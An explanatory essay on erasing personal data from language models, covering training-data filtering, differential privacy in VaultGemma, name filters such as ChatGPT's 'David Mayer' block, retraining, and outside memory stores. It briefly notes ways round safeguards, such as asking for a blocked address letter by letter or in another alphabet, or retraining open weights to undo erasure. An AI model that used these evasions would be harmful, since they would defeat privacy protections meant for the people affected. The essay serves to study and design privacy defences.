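Filtering does not stop a model from using what it reads in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about the hazardous material. A chatbot that searches the web could likewise repeat the councillor's address from a live page. Circuit breaking made the models less able to use a supplied passage, but no combination of defences withstood a supplied passage and retraining together.

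It is uncertain how far these results apply to personal data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as rudeness. A home address is a precise fact, but it is far easier to find texts on virology with a list of terms than to find every page from which someone could work out where a particular woman lives.

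### Limiting what any one page can teach

Differential privacy does not depend on finding the address. During training, the program limits how far each example can move the weights, then adds random noise to hide much of the remaining effect. Suppose D and D′ are two training collections that differ in one example. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set R of possible models,

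Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ

This resembles the formal test for erasure, but here it limits the effect of an example before anyone has asked for its removal.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights trained in this way from the start. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ at most about one in nine billion. Since e² is about 7.4, adding one example can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the allowance δ. If models trained without the councillor's page gave her address 1% of the time, models trained with the page would give it at most about 7.4% of the time on average. In the earlier example, ordinary training raised the rate to 80%.

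The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If a second sequence also contains her address, the permitted factor becomes e⁴, or about 55, and the limit rises to 55%. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), a document could enter the training text up to seven times. With seven copies, the permitted factor would exceed a million, and the guarantee would offer no protection. In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially cannot supply a fact found in only one sequence but can generally supply one found in many. They would prefer to protect all of a user's data together where developers can tell whose data it is, but this is seldom possible for web text.

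Tests of VaultGemma fit this description. Google gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested it on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of these word for word, compared with 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights. It therefore gives much less protection to a person whose details appear on many pages.

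Training with differential privacy also requires each step to average over a huge number of examples, about 518,000 sequences for VaultGemma, to keep the added noise tolerable. The model still scored far below Gemma 3, a similar-sized Google model without this protection, and on some tests it did only about as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
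|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

A model that has not learned a fact may invent one. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked each claim. About 40% of the claims by the differentially private VaultGemma were correct, compared with 50% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2, which was released before the test articles existed, did as well as VaultGemma.

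In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts. With ε at 30, the model learned only the facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data, and with ε at 13 or below it learned none. These thresholds come from a tiny dataset and do not apply directly to VaultGemma, whose training could average the noise over far more text. But they illustrate how differential privacy limits the learning of all kinds of rare facts, including harmless ones.

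### Filters and the "David Mayer" case

A filter leaves the model unchanged and checks its inputs or outputs. *ICCU* tests a version in which a second language model receives a list of names and judges whether each question refers to anyone on it. Such a filter costs little and can start working within days. It would probably miss "Who lives at 14 Mill Lane?", because the question doesn't name the councillor. A filter on the answers would catch her name.

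OpenAI lets people ask it to remove verifiable personal data from its models' answers. Name filters can work badly, however, as an incident in late 2024 showed. When users asked ChatGPT "Who is David Mayer?", it began to answer, then deleted the text and displayed an error message, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the chat ended if the name appeared anywhere in the user's prompt. The same happened with the names of the law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

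OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and the company soon removed the block. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still caused the error, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had made false claims. Willison (2024) points out that many people on the list had complained that the chatbot defamed them.

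The block affected everyone called David Mayer, whoever OpenAI had meant to protect, if anyone. It also stopped harmless uses of the names, so a student who pasted in an article that mentioned Zittrain would have ended the conversation. And it drew attention to the people on the list, as users went looking for more names that would break the chatbot. Willison notes that the same names caused no trouble in OpenAI's separate interface for developers, so the block must have been in the ChatGPT apps and not in the model.

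Blocking the councillor's name would be a poor answer to her request, because constituents could no longer ask how she voted. A better filter would block only answers that linked her to her address. Users could still try to get round it by asking for the address in another alphabet or one letter at a time. The developer would also have to keep a record of the address to recognise it, although she had asked for it to be deleted.

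### Waiting for the next model

A developer can also collect requests and leave the pages out the next time it trains a model from scratch. This adds little cost, since the company is going to train that model anyway, but people have to wait. Suppose a company releases a new model every 12 months and fixes the training text three months before each release. A request that arrives just before the text is fixed takes effect in three months, and one that arrives just after takes 15. The average wait is nine months, during which the old model still has the address.

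The company must also retire the old model, keep the page out of later crawls, and check any training text that the old model wrote. Some experts doubt that companies will retrain from scratch often enough for this to work.

Even then, one new model may not be enough to protect everyone, because removing some people's data can expose other people's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects*, it took four rounds of removal and retraining before the same 25,000 prompts turned up nothing new. With one new model a year, four rounds would take four years.

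### Keeping personal information outside the model

Personal data is easier to delete from an outside store than from the weights because the company can find it in the store as text. Some researchers design language models to keep factual details in an outside database from the start.

To delete information fully, a company must find the original record and anything the software made from it, which may include a summary, a numerical version used for searching, or a saved answer. In their September 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues call it "split forgetting" when information is deleted in one place but survives in another. For example, a user's old address might pass from a chat into a summary of her profile, and from there into a stored answer. If the company deletes only the chat, the assistant can still give the address. A backup could also restore the chat later.

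In one experiment, researchers planted made-up secrets in 50 chat histories and had a model save both the original messages and summaries of the key facts. After they deleted only the messages, the leakage score was 0.20 for a Gemma model and 0.22 for GPT-4o-mini, where zero means no secret came back word for word. Writing new summaries after the deletion halved these scores. Deleting everything derived from the messages, or replacing the secrets with a marker, brought them to zero. The experiment did not test whether later conversations or updates could bring the secrets back.

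Some saved information is inferred by the assistant, so there is no original statement to delete. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article for the law firm ZwillGen, Loomba and Leong (2026) describe a hypothetical user with a gluten allergy who asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend. The assistant might wrongly conclude that the user no longer has the allergy, and save that. Searching for the user's own words would not find this note, so the company would have to search for everything it had concluded about that person.

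Deletion is even harder when an assistant acts for its user. It may have copied an address into a calendar, an email or a delivery company's system, or passed it to another company's assistant. The assistant's provider can ask other companies to delete their copies, but as Xu and colleagues stress, an acknowledgement does not show that they have done so. If two systems share a memory, the copy in one can also restore what someone deleted from the other.

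Deleting a record from a store also doesn't change what the model learned in training. In a trial with medical questions, researchers removed the target entries from a model's memory and tried to remove the same information from its weights. Searches of the memory then found none of the entries, but the model still answered 73% of the questions correctly. It may have worked out some of the answers from general medical knowledge. But if the councillor's address was in the pre-training text, clearing every store would not stop the model from giving it.

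### Is it enough to prevent disclosure?

The main objection to filters is that they leave the data in the weights. An employee could switch the filter off, a thief could copy the weights, or a user could find a wording that gets past it. The developer could also remove the filter years later, when nobody remembers why it was there. Even a filter that works does nothing for someone who objects to a company profiting from her data at all.

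The reply is that the councillor wants strangers not to find out where she lives, and a filter that reliably prevents this gives her what she asked for, even if the address stays in the weights. The filter also leaves intact what the model knows about her colleagues. Erasure is often less different from filtering than it sounds, because common erasure methods also leave traces in the weights. A developer who relies on one of these methods may believe that the address is gone and stop checking whether the model reveals it.

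For a hosted model, I find the reply convincing when the harm comes from disclosure, as long as the developer applies the filter to every product that uses the model and keeps testing it. The developer should describe the filter honestly as a block. The developer should also remove the page from future training text, so that her safety does not depend on the filter forever.

### When anyone can download the weights

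Filtering fails once the weights are public, because anyone can run the model without the filter. Erasure after training is little better, since further training can undo it. The developer also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

| Measure | Only the developer runs the model | The weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Removing data before training | Protects people in future models | Protects people in every copy, but cannot help with requests made after release |
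| Differential privacy | Limits rare details without a request | Gives the same protection in every copy |
| Output filter | Can block an address within days | Users can leave it out |
| Next scheduled retraining | Works after months, once the old model is gone | Does not change old copies |
| Outside store | The developer can delete records and derived copies | Works only for data that stays on the developer's servers |

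A developer that plans to publish a model therefore has to deal with personal data before training, when few of the people in the training text know they are in it. It could invite removal requests before training, but most people would never hear about it. Masking private contact details by default would protect many more people. Differential privacy could protect some of those whose details the masking tool missed, but it would reduce the model's quality by an amount that few developers of leading models are likely to accept.

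Outside stores suit open models better than filters do, since a developer can publish the weights and keep the database private. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest leaving hazardous knowledge out of the weights and letting only trusted users' chatbots look it up. A council could do the same with its members' addresses, so that only its staff could find them through a chatbot.
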